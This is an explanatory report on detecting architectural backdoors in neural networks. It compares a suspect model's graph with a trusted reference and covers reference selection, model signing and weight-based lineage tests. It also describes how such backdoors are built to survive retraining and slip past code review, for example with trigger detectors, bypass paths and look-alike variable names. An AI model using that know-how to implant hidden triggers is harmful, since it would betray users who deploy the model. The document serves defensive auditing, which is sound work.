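# Auditing a neural network's structure by comparison with a trusted reference model

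## What a structural audit compares, and what it asks

A structural audit compares the computation graph of one model, the suspect, with that of a model the auditor trusts, the reference, and looks for operations or connections that only the suspect has. A neural network's computation graph consists of its mathematical operations and the connections that pass results between them in a fixed order. The numbers those operations use are called weights, or parameters, and are learned during training. Organisations need such audits because training a model from scratch is expensive, so most download a model or pay someone to train one, and whoever trained or packaged it may have put something in it that ordinary testing will not reveal.

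### The graph and the weights

A model is a function f(x; G, θ), where x is the input, G is the graph and θ (theta) is the full set of weights. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early and much-cited paper on hidden behaviour in neural networks, similarly separates the learned parameters from the number of layers, their sizes and the choice of non-linear function. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) uses A, for architecture, where this report uses G. "Architecture" often means a general design, as described in a paper or source file, whereas G refers to the specific operations and connections in one model.

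A small network that reads handwritten digits might have three layers. Its input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, laid out as a row of 784 numbers, and its output is ten probabilities, one per digit. Gu and colleagues write a layer's output as aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). The layer multiplies the previous layer's output aᵢ₋₁ by a matrix of weights wᵢ, adds a vector of further weights bᵢ (the biases), and applies a fixed function φ to every element. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer instead uses softmax, which turns ten scores into probabilities.

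With layers of 128, 64 and 10 units, the graph is a chain of nine operators (nodes). MatMul is the matrix product, here with the data on the left.

| Operator | Weights it uses | Size of its output |
|---|---|---|
| MatMul | w₁, 784 × 128 | 1 × 128 |
| Add | b₁, 128 | 1 × 128 |
| ReLU | none | 1 × 128 |
| MatMul | w₂, 128 × 64 | 1 × 64 |
| Add | b₂, 64 | 1 × 64 |
| ReLU | none | 1 × 64 |
| MatMul | w₃, 64 × 10 | 1 × 10 |
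| Add | b₃, 10 | 1 × 10 |
| Softmax | none | 1 × 10 |

G consists of the nine operators, the order in which they connect, and the sizes of the arrays that pass between them. θ consists of the 109,386 numbers in w₁ to w₃ and b₁ to b₃. Retraining the same network to tell ten kinds of clothing apart may change every number in θ but leaves the nine operators unchanged. Someone can also change G without changing any weights, by inserting a tenth operator.

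### What an exported file holds

A developer usually trains a model in a framework such as PyTorch and then exports it to a format made for deployment. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is an open format of this kind. *ShadowGenes* (Schulz and Evans, 2025), a paper on recognising model families by their graphs, lists TensorFlow, CoreML, OpenVINO and Caffe as other formats that include a graph.

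An ONNX file lists the model's inputs and outputs, its nodes and its initializers. Each node calls one operator and names the values it reads and produces. When a node reads a value that an earlier node produced, the shared name forms an edge between them. The ONNX specification forbids cycles, so data flows only from input to output. In an example from Microsoft's *Graphs and IR*, an input declared as float32[1, 3, 224, 224] is one image with three colour channels and 224 by 224 pixels, in 32-bit numbers. Initializers are constant arrays inside the file and normally include the learned weights.

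These arrays are tensors, which can have any number of dimensions, including zero. ONNX's specification defines a tensor as a list of values paired with a shape, and counts two tensors as equal only when both match. This definition is convenient for an auditor because it separates the shape of w₁ (784 × 128), which belongs to the graph, from its 100,352 values, which belong to the weights. A comparison of graphs checks the shapes and ignores the values.

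A real file doesn't separate G and θ as cleanly as the formula does. Operators also have attributes, which are fixed settings, and the specification mentions coefficients from training as a common use for them, so some learned numbers may be stored outside the initializers. An attribute can also hold an entire second graph. The If operator, which runs one of two branches depending on a condition, stores both branches as attributes, so an auditor who reads only the top-level list of nodes will miss their contents.

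An operator's name alone does not determine what it computes. ONNX's introductory documentation gives the example of Add, which the format's maintainers revised in versions 6, 7, 13 and 14 of the operator set. A graph that declares version 12 uses the definition of Add from version 7, while a graph that declares version 15 uses the one from version 14. Developers may also define their own operators.

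Many models in use were made by fine-tuning someone else's model, which means training it further, usually for a narrower task. The original is called the base model. If the base is f(x; G, θ₀), the fine-tuned model is normally f(x; G, θ₀ + ΔW), with the same graph G and a weight difference ΔW. An auditor obtains ΔW by subtracting the base's weights from the suspect's, tensor by tensor. Gu and colleagues describe a common variant in which the user replaces the last few layers and trains only those. Turning a digit reader into a reader of 26 letters this way would change w₃ to 64 × 26, an innocent change to the graph. Because fine-tuning changes the graph so little, the base model is often the natural reference.

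### Backdoors and the places they occupy

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, add that the behaviour is unauthorised and that the trigger gives an attacker some control over the model. In their notation, x ⊕ τ is an ordinary input x with the trigger τ added. A clean model returns f(x) = y, and the backdoored model, given x ⊕ τ, returns a different output ŷ that the attacker controls. Gu and colleagues trained a street-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed limits when they had a special sticker on them. A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it has its intended effect.

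Security writers also use the word Trojan. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its glossary that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would become suspicious. This rarity is also why accuracy tests help so little. Gu and colleagues consider a user who accepts a model if its accuracy on held-out data reaches a target. A backdoored model can easily reach that target because the held-out data contain no trigger.

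*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, lists three places where an attacker can implant a backdoor: the training data, the weights and the architecture. A finished model file does not contain the training data, but a backdoor implanted through the data survives as a pattern in the weights.

This is because training adjusts only the network's weights. If an attacker slips images with a trigger and a false label into the training set, training adjusts the weights to fit all the labels as closely as possible, including the false ones. Gu and colleagues study outsourced training in which the user specifies the layers in advance and the trainer returns only the weights, θ. They observe that an attacker would ideally add a separate network to recognise the trigger. But the attacker can't change the user's architecture,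 so they have to find weights that make the existing layers also recognise the trigger.

An attacker who has the trained model can also edit its weights directly instead of poisoning the data. Bober-Irizar and colleagues use this method as a comparison. Both methods produce a weight backdoor, which changes θ but leaves G unchanged.

An architectural backdoor consists of operators or connections in the graph. Langford and colleagues credit Bober-Irizar and colleagues with the first, which survived complete retraining because retraining changes the weights but doesn't remove operators. An attacker can also combine methods. For example, the classification by Childress and colleagues includes a structural backdoor supported by mild data poisoning. Even then, an auditor who has only the file can examine only the graph and the weights.

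### The auditor's question

Langford and colleagues describe a user who is building a system to read number plates on a private road. To save effort, the user downloads a pre-trained model from a public hub and fine-tunes it on local images. The person who uploaded the model often drives on that road and wants to avoid detection. The model contains an architectural backdoor that makes it report a wrong number whenever a certain sticker is next to the plate. If the user then calls in an auditor, the auditor has the model file but doesn't know about the sticker.

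With a trusted copy of the model that the uploader claimed to be offering, an auditor can check whether the suspect model computes anything that the reference does not. Childress and colleagues call this comparison a graph-diff, and they advise developers to keep accurate specifications of the original architecture so that it can be done later. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, which spares them the hopeless task of guessing at stickers. But they need an actual model or specification to compare with, because models with the same name can differ in structure. Langford and colleagues give the example of ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network. The version in a widely used library differs from the published design in its striding and convolutions, and it also differs from a popular community version, though as far as anyone knows none of these versions contains a backdoor.

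It is easy to confuse the auditor's question with two others.

One question is whether the files are identical. An auditor checks this by comparing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if any byte of a file changes. If the hashes of the suspect and the reference match, and they cover everything, there is nothing left to compare. ONNX allows large tensors to be stored in a separate file, so a hash of the main file alone can leave the weights unchecked. *ShadowLogic* (2025), a paper on backdoors in the graphs of language models, warns that checksums of the weights miss changes to the graph, and recommends hashing or signing the full graph definition.

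An auditor learns very little from a hash mismatch. Changing the producer name, the description or the order of initializers changes the bytes but not the computation. Any fine-tuned model will also fail the test, since its weights have changed.

The other question is whether the two models behave the same. Users ultimately care about this question, and it is by far the hardest to answer because it concerns every possible input. The small digit reader above, with 256 shades of grey per pixel, has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, a number with 1,889 digits, and tests sample only a few thousand of them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes testing for known behaviours as relatively straightforward and assurance against unknown manipulation as the harder problem.

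A structural audit checks whether a model has the same graph as a trusted reference. Files that differ in every byte can hold the same graph. *ShadowGenes*, a research page from the AI security company HiddenLayer, compares versions of the image network ResNet50 in ONNX, CoreML and TensorFlow formats and finds the graphs computationally equivalent despite slight differences. Schulz and Evans, who work at the same company, rebuild each model's graph in a form that does not depend on the file format, keeping the operators and edges, and match it against patterns typical of known families. They correctly identified 96.42% of 1,483 models from a public collection.

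That is good evidence that a graph can be read and compared regardless of its packaging, but an audit needs a stricter test. The patterns contain wildcards so that small changes do not prevent a match, but an auditor is looking for those changes. A ResNet with a few extra operators could still be identified as a ResNet.

Two models with different graphs can also compute the same function. For example, a MatMul followed by an Add computes the same thing as the single ONNX operator Gemm with suitable settings. Models with the same graph will behave differently if their weights differ, as an honest fine-tune and its base do.

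The auditor first obtains a reference model and establishes that it deserves trust. The auditor then recovers each model's graph from its file and rewrites both graphs by fixed rules into a canonical form, which removes harmless differences of notation. Next, the auditor aligns the two graphs operator by operator and judges the residual, which is the set of operators and connections that remain unmatched. The last step is to examine the weights, even if the residual is empty. *(A)iSpy* (2026), for example, reports a clean and an attacked image classifier whose graphs agreed in all 49 nodes and in every tensor shape.

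## What hidden structure looks like in a graph

An architectural backdoor needs operators and connections both to detect its trigger and to change the model's output. The first published example, by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, modifies AlexNet, an older image classifier. AlexNet's convolutional layers pick out visual features, a pooling operator shrinks those features to a fixed size, and the last few layers turn them into a class. The researchers added a connection that carries the original image past the convolutional layers to the pooling operator, and put a small detector on it. The detector outputs something close to zero for an ordinary image and a very large number for an image with a 3-by-3 checkerboard in the corner. The model adds this output to the features, so the features of ordinary images barely change while those of triggered images are scrambled.

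The researchers deliberately built the detector from only common operators, so an auditor who searches the file for a strange one will probably find nothing. The arrangement of the operators reveals the backdoor. A backdoor meant to survive retraining needs a path from input to output that learned weights cannot cancel, and a detector that works without learned weights. If the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, the backdoor also needs components that treat the outputs unequally.

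### What each requirement leaves visible

An attacker's detector would have no fixed pattern to match if learned weights came between it and the input. After a few convolutional layers, an image has become a set of intermediate numbers whose meaning depends on the weights. Retraining the network produces a different set, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that the convolutional filters swap places even when the data stay the same. They therefore connected their detector to the original image.

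Learnable weights after the detector are a smaller problem. If the detector fires by mistake during training, the rest of the network may learn to counteract it, for instance by learning the same function and subtracting it. This happened with some of the designs Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried, so in their 2022 preprint they called for a path from input to output with no learnable weights. In the published version, they describe such a path as an ideal. Their own detector feeds into the middle of the network, with several trained layers after it, and this works as long as the detector rarely fires by mistake during training. An auditor should therefore look for a bypass that starts at the input but shouldn't expect it to run all the way to the output.

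In the nine-operator digit reader described earlier, the input has one outgoing edge, to the first MatMul. A copy with this kind of backdoor would have a second edge leaving the input and, further down, an extra operator where the bypass rejoins the chain. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest that a defender could reject every architecture with a direct connection from input to output. That rule seems too broad, because benign networks can have bypasses too. Langford and colleagues, for example, print the graph of the object detector YOLOv5 and remark that its lower part looks a lot like a backdoor, though it is not one. An auditor who has a reference model only has to check whether the reference has the same bypass.

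The detector must also keep working after retraining, so it is a chain of operators that use no learned weights. In the digit reader, only ReLU and Softmax have no learned weights, and each directly follows an Add that has them. Such a chain, five or six operators long and starting at the input, would stand out there, though it might not in a larger network.

The original detector recognised only checkerboards. Langford and colleagues showed how to build one for any pattern by assembling logic gates from ordinary arithmetic operators. They searched for ways to make one basic gate from four operations and found 1,067 exact versions and another 7,709 that were nearly exact. The number grows quickly as more operations are allowed, so no list of forbidden patterns could be complete. A comparison with a reference doesn't need such a list, because any chain that the reference lacks will remain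 unmatched, whatever its operators are.

Some detectors also contain fixed constants, such as a stored copy of the trigger. An exported file may store these among the initializers with the learned weights, where they are easy to overlook. Comparing the graphs should still reveal them as arrays that no operator in the reference uses.

An attacker who wants to force a particular class must also make the graph treat one output differently from the rest. In most classifiers, the last layer computes every score with the same operations, and only the weights differ. An attacker who doesn't know what the weights will be can disturb the features but can't predict which class will result. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried adding the detector's signal to one output neuron only. After complete retraining, the backdoor produced the chosen class every time, whichever class they picked. They still used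 only untargeted backdoors in their main experiments, because an unusual output layer is much easier to see. In the digit reader, a targeted backdoor of this kind would appear as operators between the last Add and the Softmax that affect only one of the ten scores.

Structure like this might arise innocently, since many networks now come from automated architecture search, in which a program tries out connections and keeps those that perform well. Bober-Irizar and colleagues altered one such program, DARTS, so that it favoured architectures that fail when the trigger is present. The resulting networks did only negligibly worse on triggered images, and fine-tuning removed the effect within a few epochs (passes through the training data). They suspect that DARTS can't produce connections complex enough for a working backdoor. Langford and colleagues mention a later search, by other researchers,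 that did find architectural backdoors. The wiring of a searched network is often so irregular that an inspector has little sense of what would count as odd.

### Why accuracy and retraining don't expose it

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their backdoor with two weight backdoors, the poisoning attack from *BadNets* and direct editing of a trained network. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, on which random guessing scores 10%. They trained 50 models with each attack and, among those with normal accuracy of at least 75%, reported the one with the largest ratio of normal to triggered accuracy. This makes the attacks look more effective than they typically are, though a real attacker could also pick the best of 50.

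| Attack | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% |

A user who checks accuracy only on images without the trigger would see a loss of 1.2 percentage points from the architectural backdoor, which is easy to attribute to chance. The checkerboard lowers even the clean model's accuracy by 3.6 points, so a small drop on marked images is not evidence of a backdoor. On these figures, the architectural attack is about as strong as BadNets, and its advantage appears only once the user starts to train the model.

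For the fine-tuning test, Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained models on 19,829 images of German traffic signs and then fine-tuned them on 3,158 images of Belgian ones. The handcrafted backdoor disappeared after a single epoch, while the BadNets backdoor faded gradually. The architectural backdoor remained throughout, although the class it produced sometimes changed.

They then took models trained on CIFAR-10, reset every weight to a random value, and trained the networks to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. The networks that had carried BadNets or handcrafted backdoors were now no more sensitive to the checkerboard than a clean one. The network with the architectural backdoor labelled every face with the checkerboard as Will Smith, which reduced its accuracy on those faces to the level of random guessing. Its accuracy on ordinary faces was also modestly lower. The same pattern held when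 they retrained on CIFAR-10 and on the German signs.

That loss of accuracy came from the detector, which let a little signal through even when no trigger was present. Langford and colleagues removed the leak. In the same CIFAR-10 setting, one of their backdoors left accuracy on ordinary inputs at 81.4%, the same as the clean model's, and cut accuracy on triggered inputs to 10.0%. The backdoor's survival through training no longer depends on luck either. In one of their constructions, the added operators override the network's output whenever the trigger is present, whatever the weights are. Triggered inputs then produce no corrections to the earlier layers, so training cannot undo the backdoor.

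In one check, they trained models with and without a backdoor from the same random starting point and found that the learned weights were identical bit for bit. An auditor who compared only those weights would find no difference, even though an attacker controlled one of the models.

An attacker can add a backdoor after training, so a clean training script doesn't guarantee that the deployed model is clean. Langford and colleagues also put backdoors into a trained ResNet18 that scored 92.96% on CIFAR-10. Even with deliberately imperfect detectors, accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of that figure in eight of nine cases, and fell to 90.76% in the other. In 2024 a security firm showed that backdoors of this kind also work when added directly to an exported graph.

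### Separate, shared and interleaved paths

After the detector recognises the trigger, its signal has to reach the part of the network where it does damage. Langford and colleagues classify backdoors by the route the signal takes, because the route largely determines what an inspector sees.

A separate path can run alongside the network and connect to it only at its two ends, as in the modified AlexNet. In a comparison of graphs, the residual would be a single connected branch with a clear beginning and end, so this layout is the easiest to recognise.

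On a shared path, the signal travels through the network's own layers. The detector reads and alters the data at the same point, and the ordinary operators carry the alteration to the output, so the graph has no long bypass. The residual would be a small cluster of operators where the reference has a plain edge, and someone scrolling through a large graph could easily mistake it for another activation function.

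An interleaved path alternates between the two. The signal leaves the main network, rejoins it, passes through some layers and leaves again, and several small detectors together function as one. Langford and colleagues consider these backdoors difficult to build and potentially very difficult to detect. The residual would consist of several fragments in different parts of the graph. Each might look harmless on its own, so fragments that carry data from one to the next need to be judged together.

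The classification also distinguishes detectors that rely on operators alone from those that also use stored constants, and attacks that aim at a chosen output from those that don't. Combining these two distinctions with the three paths gives twelve types. Langford and colleagues built all twelve and trained them on CIFAR-10. Every type had an attack success rate of 100% and no measurable loss of ordinary accuracy. They differed in how much they slowed the model and how many lines they added to a minimal version of the source code.

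| Path and aim | Extra run time, operators only | Extra run time, with constants | Added lines, operators only | Added lines, with constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, chosen output | 6.0% | 4.6% | 7 | 8 |
| Separate, any error | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6 | 9 |
| Shared, chosen output | 11,380% | 4.5% | over 100 | over 100 |
| Shared, any error | 3.5% | 4.4% | 6 | 8 |
| Interleaved, chosen output | 7.7% | 6.2% | 20 | 16 |
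| Interleaved, any error | 8.0% | 6.4% | 22 | 15 |

The reported medians are 5.4% extra run time and 9 added lines. Each is the lower of the two middle values among twelve; averaging the middle values gives 5.7% and 12 lines. Both increases are small either way, and an auditor without a clean copy to time on the same machine could hardly notice a 5% slowdown.

The exception is a shared path designed to produce a chosen output class. Its signal travels through the network's own layers, so it has to resemble the features of that class, which takes more operators as the data becomes more complex. In the version without constants, the model took about 115 times as long to run. Such a backdoor would be hard to miss, so attackers will probably choose another kind.

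Langford and colleagues also relaxed the requirement that a detector read the input. It can use any data whose meaning the attacker knows without knowing the weights, including the raw input, features from layers that nobody will retrain, and the model's output scores. One of their examples, in the image classifier GoogLeNet, uses only these scores. It activates when an image shows features common to three particular classes, so the trigger is a combination of concepts rather than a visible mark. An auditor who followed only the edges leaving the input would miss this detector, so the end of the graph needs to be checked as carefully as the beginning.

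Servers usually process requests from several users together, as a batch, and each user's result should depend only on that user's own input. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes graph backdoors that break this separation, letting one user obtain another's data or control the other's response. In the graph, an auditor would look for operators that move values between positions in the batch where the reference keeps them apart. Even a familiar type of operator can do this if it has an unfamiliar setting.

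### How well people find it by reading

Most developers read the source code or a summary of the model's layers and never look at the graph, but the summary can be misleading. Langford and colleagues show a small network whose backdoor doesn't appear in the framework's own description of the model, because it lists the layers but not the arithmetic between them. They warn that torchviz, a tool for drawing networks, hides most architectural backdoors because it shows only components that have weights.

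To test how people judge the code itself, the researchers recruited 11 participants from a university computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five doctoral students. The participants first saw pairs of image classifiers, with a minute to read each, and said which they preferred. In six of the pairs, one model had a backdoor, and participants chose that model in 12 of 36 comparisons. Their reasons were mostly simplicity, coding style and familiarity. A few noticed the strange code but dismissed it.

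In the next part, the researchers explained what an architectural backdoor does, warned that the models might contain one, and gave participants two minutes with each file. The paper's headline figure is that participants found the backdoor about 37% of the time. Its detailed counts add up to 11 of 30, which matches that figure, but the printed total is 10. The text gives 10 of 55, which also includes 25 readings of clean models. Participants were unsure of about half of their correct answers. They also flagged something harmless in 10 of the 25 readings of clean models.

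Detection rates varied widely between the backdoors. Four of five people found the one in EfficientNetV2, but only one of eight found the one in GoogLeNet that reads the output scores. Another backdoor used Cyrillic and Coptic letters that look just like an x, so several variables looked like one. Only one of six readers found it, even though the code editor displayed a warning about unusual characters. This trick should fail against an auditor who works from the exported graph, because each edge shows which operator receives a value, however the variable's name looks.

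Instead, readers most often suspected a standard piece of code that downloads trained weights from a web link, followed by code that rescales the input with hard-coded numbers. Neither is an architectural backdoor, though a download could bring in a weight backdoor. The readers had a reasonable sense of where an attack might enter, but they couldn't tell whether one had.

The study involved 11 people and many different models, so it can't support statistical conclusions, and Langford and colleagues ask readers to treat it as anecdotal evidence. The participants were also mostly students working under time pressure. A professional with a full day would presumably do better, but how much better is unknown.

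In January 2024 the same researchers gave the six backdoored files to two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Bard. GPT-3.5 flagged only the look-alike letters, which it described as a possible typing error. When asked whether anything looked suspicious, Bard identified about half of the backdoors, and the researchers judged that it generally did better than their participants. But when asked the same question about two clean models, it also flagged five harmless parts of a ResNet and four of a vision transformer. Both chatbots are now several generations out of date, so these results are a poor guide to what current language models can do.

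A newer study suggests that people, at least, haven't become better at this. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) gave 14 machine-learning practitioners, mostly doctoral students and three from industry, the files defining two models that handle both images and text, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. Each model came in a clean and a backdoored version, and the backdoor changed only 1 to 1.5% of a file. Participants had 15 minutes to choose which version of each model they preferred. Eight preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL, ten preferred the backdoored BLIP, and nobody raised a security concern. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL. Nobody found the one in BLIP, and several participants flagged ordinary components instead.

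Briglia and colleagues also caution that their sample is too small to yield a detection rate, but they point out that the task was easier than a real audit because participants received exactly the files that mattered rather than having to search a whole repository. Participants even had a clean copy of each model beside the backdoored one, though they didn't know which copy to trust and had to compare the two by eye.

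## Choosing a reference model and establishing that it can be trusted

A comparison shows only how two graphs differ, so an auditor has to know first which model to trust. The result is no more reliable than the evidence that the reference is the right model and that nobody has tampered with it.

### Four possible references

If the suspect is supposedly a copy or a fine-tune of a published model, the obvious reference is the publisher's own release. It contains weights as well as a graph, so the auditor can use it for both comparisons. If the residual is empty, the auditor can conclude that nobody added structure after the release, though the publisher may have added some before it. In the number-plate example, the auditor would get the release from its original publisher, not from the uploader, and would check the exact version. A matching name is not enough, because an attacker can re-register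 a name that an earlier model used. Langford and colleagues mention such attacks on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models.

An auditor can also build a reference by reviewing the source code that defines the architecture, running it on a clean machine and exporting the graph. The weights can be random, because the comparison ignores their values. A match shows that the suspect model contains only what the source describes, which rules out an addition made during export or later. It doesn't rule out a backdoor in the source itself. Catching one depends on the review, and the readers in Langford and colleagues' study missed most of the backdoors even after a warning.

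A written specification, such as a research paper or design document, has the advantage that compromised software can't alter it on its way to the auditor. But few specifications describe individual operators. An auditor can use one to check the number of layers, their sizes and the main connections, and to question any path it omits. Such a path, for example a small chain of arithmetic between two layers, might be a backdoor or a detail the writer left out.

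The remaining candidate is an independent implementation, written by someone else from the same paper. Its author probably had no contact with whoever tampered with the suspect, so an empty residual is good evidence. But empty residuals are rare here, because two programmers seldom make all the same choices.

### When one name covers several architectures

Langford and colleagues' ResNet18 example shows how a trustworthy reference can still be the wrong one, but one detail is incorrect. They say that the version in PyTorch's model library differs from the original paper's in its bottleneck blocks, which are groups of three convolutions. ResNet18 has no such blocks; they appear in ResNet50 and larger versions. In three blocks of the original ResNet50, the first convolution halves the width and height of the image, while in the library's version the second convolution does this. The two versions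 have the same operators in the same order and differ only in the operators' settings and the size of one array.

The popular community version of ResNet18 differs from the library's. Its author wrote it for the tiny images of CIFAR-10, so it starts with a small convolution, while the library's version starts with a larger one followed by a pooling operator. If an auditor compared a suspect model built from the community code with the library's version, the pooling operator would appear to be missing, but only because the auditor had used the wrong reference.

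Langford and colleagues add that developers expect such discrepancies and seldom verify a model's integrity, so an attacker's extra operator can pass for one more variant. The auditor should therefore ask which repository, version and settings the suspect's developer used, and fix the reference before looking at the residual. If the developer can't say, the auditor can compare the suspect with every plausible variant and keep the closest, but must still explain anything that remains unmatched.

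### What a signature proves

A hash recorded earlier shows that a file hasn't changed since then. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that it can't show the file was ever the right one. A digital signature also identifies who vouched for the file.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes the format that several large companies have agreed on. The signer computes a hash of every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. The auditor recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature with the matching public key. A single manifest can cover the weights, configuration and tokenizer (the component that splits text into units), which avoids the problem of an ONNX file whose weights are stored unchecked in a second file.

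The auditor also has to know whose signature to expect. OMS accepts company certificates, bare keys and self-issued certificates, and anyone can issue a certificate in any name. Another option is Sigstore, a service that ties a short-lived certificate to an online identity. In each case the auditor needs to get the publisher's real key or identity from somewhere other than the download page, because an attacker who replaced the model could also replace the key on that page.

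A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the listed files since the named party signed them, but not that the model was clean when it was signed. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication, and recommends signing at both points. NVIDIA says it signs models just before publishing them in its catalogue, so its signature can reveal changes made in the catalogue or during download, but not earlier ones.

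CoSAI separates such integrity claims from provenance claims, which describe the process and inputs that produced a model, and from claims about the model's properties, such as a test score. A provenance record is more useful for a structural audit. If it identifies the exact version of the source code, the auditor can rebuild the graph from that code without having to trust the publisher's file.

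A malicious file can have an accurate provenance record. In December 2024 attackers compromised Ultralytics, the company behind the YOLO image models. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, recounts that the first malicious releases of its software package came from the company's own release process and carried valid provenance records. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and those releases had no provenance records. The records helped investigators tell the two batches apart, but a user who accepted any release with a valid record would have installed the first batch.

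### How much publishers sign and record

Signing is still new for models. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, making NGC the first major hub to do this. HiddenLayer, which helped write the OMS standard, says that Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. When Sigstore released *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the package index still listed this tool, the main one for signing models, as early-stage (alpha) software. CoSAI describes three levels of maturity: signing a single model, linking its signature to those of the models it came from, and signing structured records of how developers made it. OMS began with the first level, and its designers left provenance records for future releases.

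Many people also run quantised copies of a model rather than the files its publisher signed. These copies store the weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for such copies. Of the 198 they could assess, none recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate its file bit for bit from the full-precision weights. By comparison, more than 96% of the software packages in Debian, a version of Linux, come out identical when someone rebuilds them.

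The zero is partly due to the format, because GGUF has no field for the compiler and processor settings that affect the result. The files are often reproducible. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings and recreated seven of eight files exactly. A GGUF file holds weights and settings, but the program that runs it supplies the graph, so the missing records matter mostly when comparing weights. An auditor who receives a quantised suspect can still use the signed original as a reference, but usually has no signature linking the two and must establish the connection another way.

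### Checking the claimed base

The description published with a model may name the wrong base model, by mistake or on purpose. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) notes that a model presented as trained from scratch may be a modified copy of another. The auditor therefore has to check the stated origin against the model file, starting with the architecture.

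ShadowGenes, Schulz and Evans's method for recognising model families, divides a model's graph into blocks, which are runs of operators with no branch or merge. A family's signature is a pattern that specifies several blocks, the connections between them and how often the arrangement must recur. Schulz and Evans wrote signatures for 101 of the 104 families in a public ONNX collection. The mean recognition rate was 97.49%, and 99.51% of the identifications were correct. The recognition rate was much lower for some families, such as MNASNet (8 of 15 models) and EfficientNet (135 of 166).

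These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers refined their signatures while testing them on the same collection. They also report no tests on tampered graphs, and the method ignores constants, which some trigger detectors use. An auditor can use the method to identify which reference to fetch, but not to decide whether the suspect is clean.

Recognising the family doesn't identify the base either, since unrelated models often share an architecture. To identify the base, the auditor needs the weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models started training from the same random numbers. The test uses the order of the hidden units, the elements of a network's intermediate layers. Each unit corresponds to one row of a weight matrix. If two models were trained from different random numbers, unit 5 of one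 doesn't particularly resemble unit 5 of the other. Fine-tuning changes the units without reordering them, so each unit of a fine-tuned model still resembles the same-numbered unit of its base.

The test compares every row of one matrix with every row of the other and finds the one-to-one pairing that makes the rows as similar as possible overall. It then measures how close that pairing is to the original order with the Spearman rank correlation,

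r = 1 − 6 Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of hidden units and π(i) is the unit paired with unit i. With four units, the pairing 1, 2, 3, 4 gives r = 1, and the pairing 3, 1, 4, 2 gives r = 0. From r, the test calculates a p-value, the probability of so high a correlation if the models were unrelated. The researchers repeat this for each layer and combine the results.

They ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 language models that share the Llama-7B architecture, and it correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The table compares Meta's Llama 2 with eight of the other models. The output divergence measures how differently two models predict the next word, on a logarithmic scale where values closer to zero mean a larger difference.

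| Compared with Llama 2 | Related? | Output divergence (log) | p-value from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (first version) | no | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | no | −10.40 | 0.16 |
| Amber | no | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA | no | −8.38 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | yes | −10.87 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama | yes | −10.62 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | yes | −10.24 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Orca 2 | yes | −10.34 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

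An auditor could easily choose the wrong base for Vicuna. Version 1.5 is a fine-tune of Llama 2, but version 1.1 is a fine-tune of the first Llama. Both have the same architecture, so Llama 2 would pass a graph comparison as the base of either. Subtracting Llama 2's weights from Vicuna 1.1's would give large and meaningless differences in every layer.

Outputs are a poor guide to whether one model descends from another. Judged by outputs, Llama 2 looks more like the unrelated first Llama than like CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) found a similar problem with a fingerprint based on the words a model's later layers favour. Models trained independently on the same data scored 0.48 for similarity, while fine-tunes of a shared base scored only 0.39. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random seeds, and their weight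 test did not mistake them for related models.

It also worked after heavy fine-tuning. Llemma's developers had trained the model on 750 billion further tokens (units of text), more than a third of the number used in Llama 2's original training. However, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that extensive further training, or pruning that removes whole parts of a network, can weaken weight-based fingerprints. *SELF* (2025) found that two earlier fingerprints missed some fine-tuned relatives of Llama 2.

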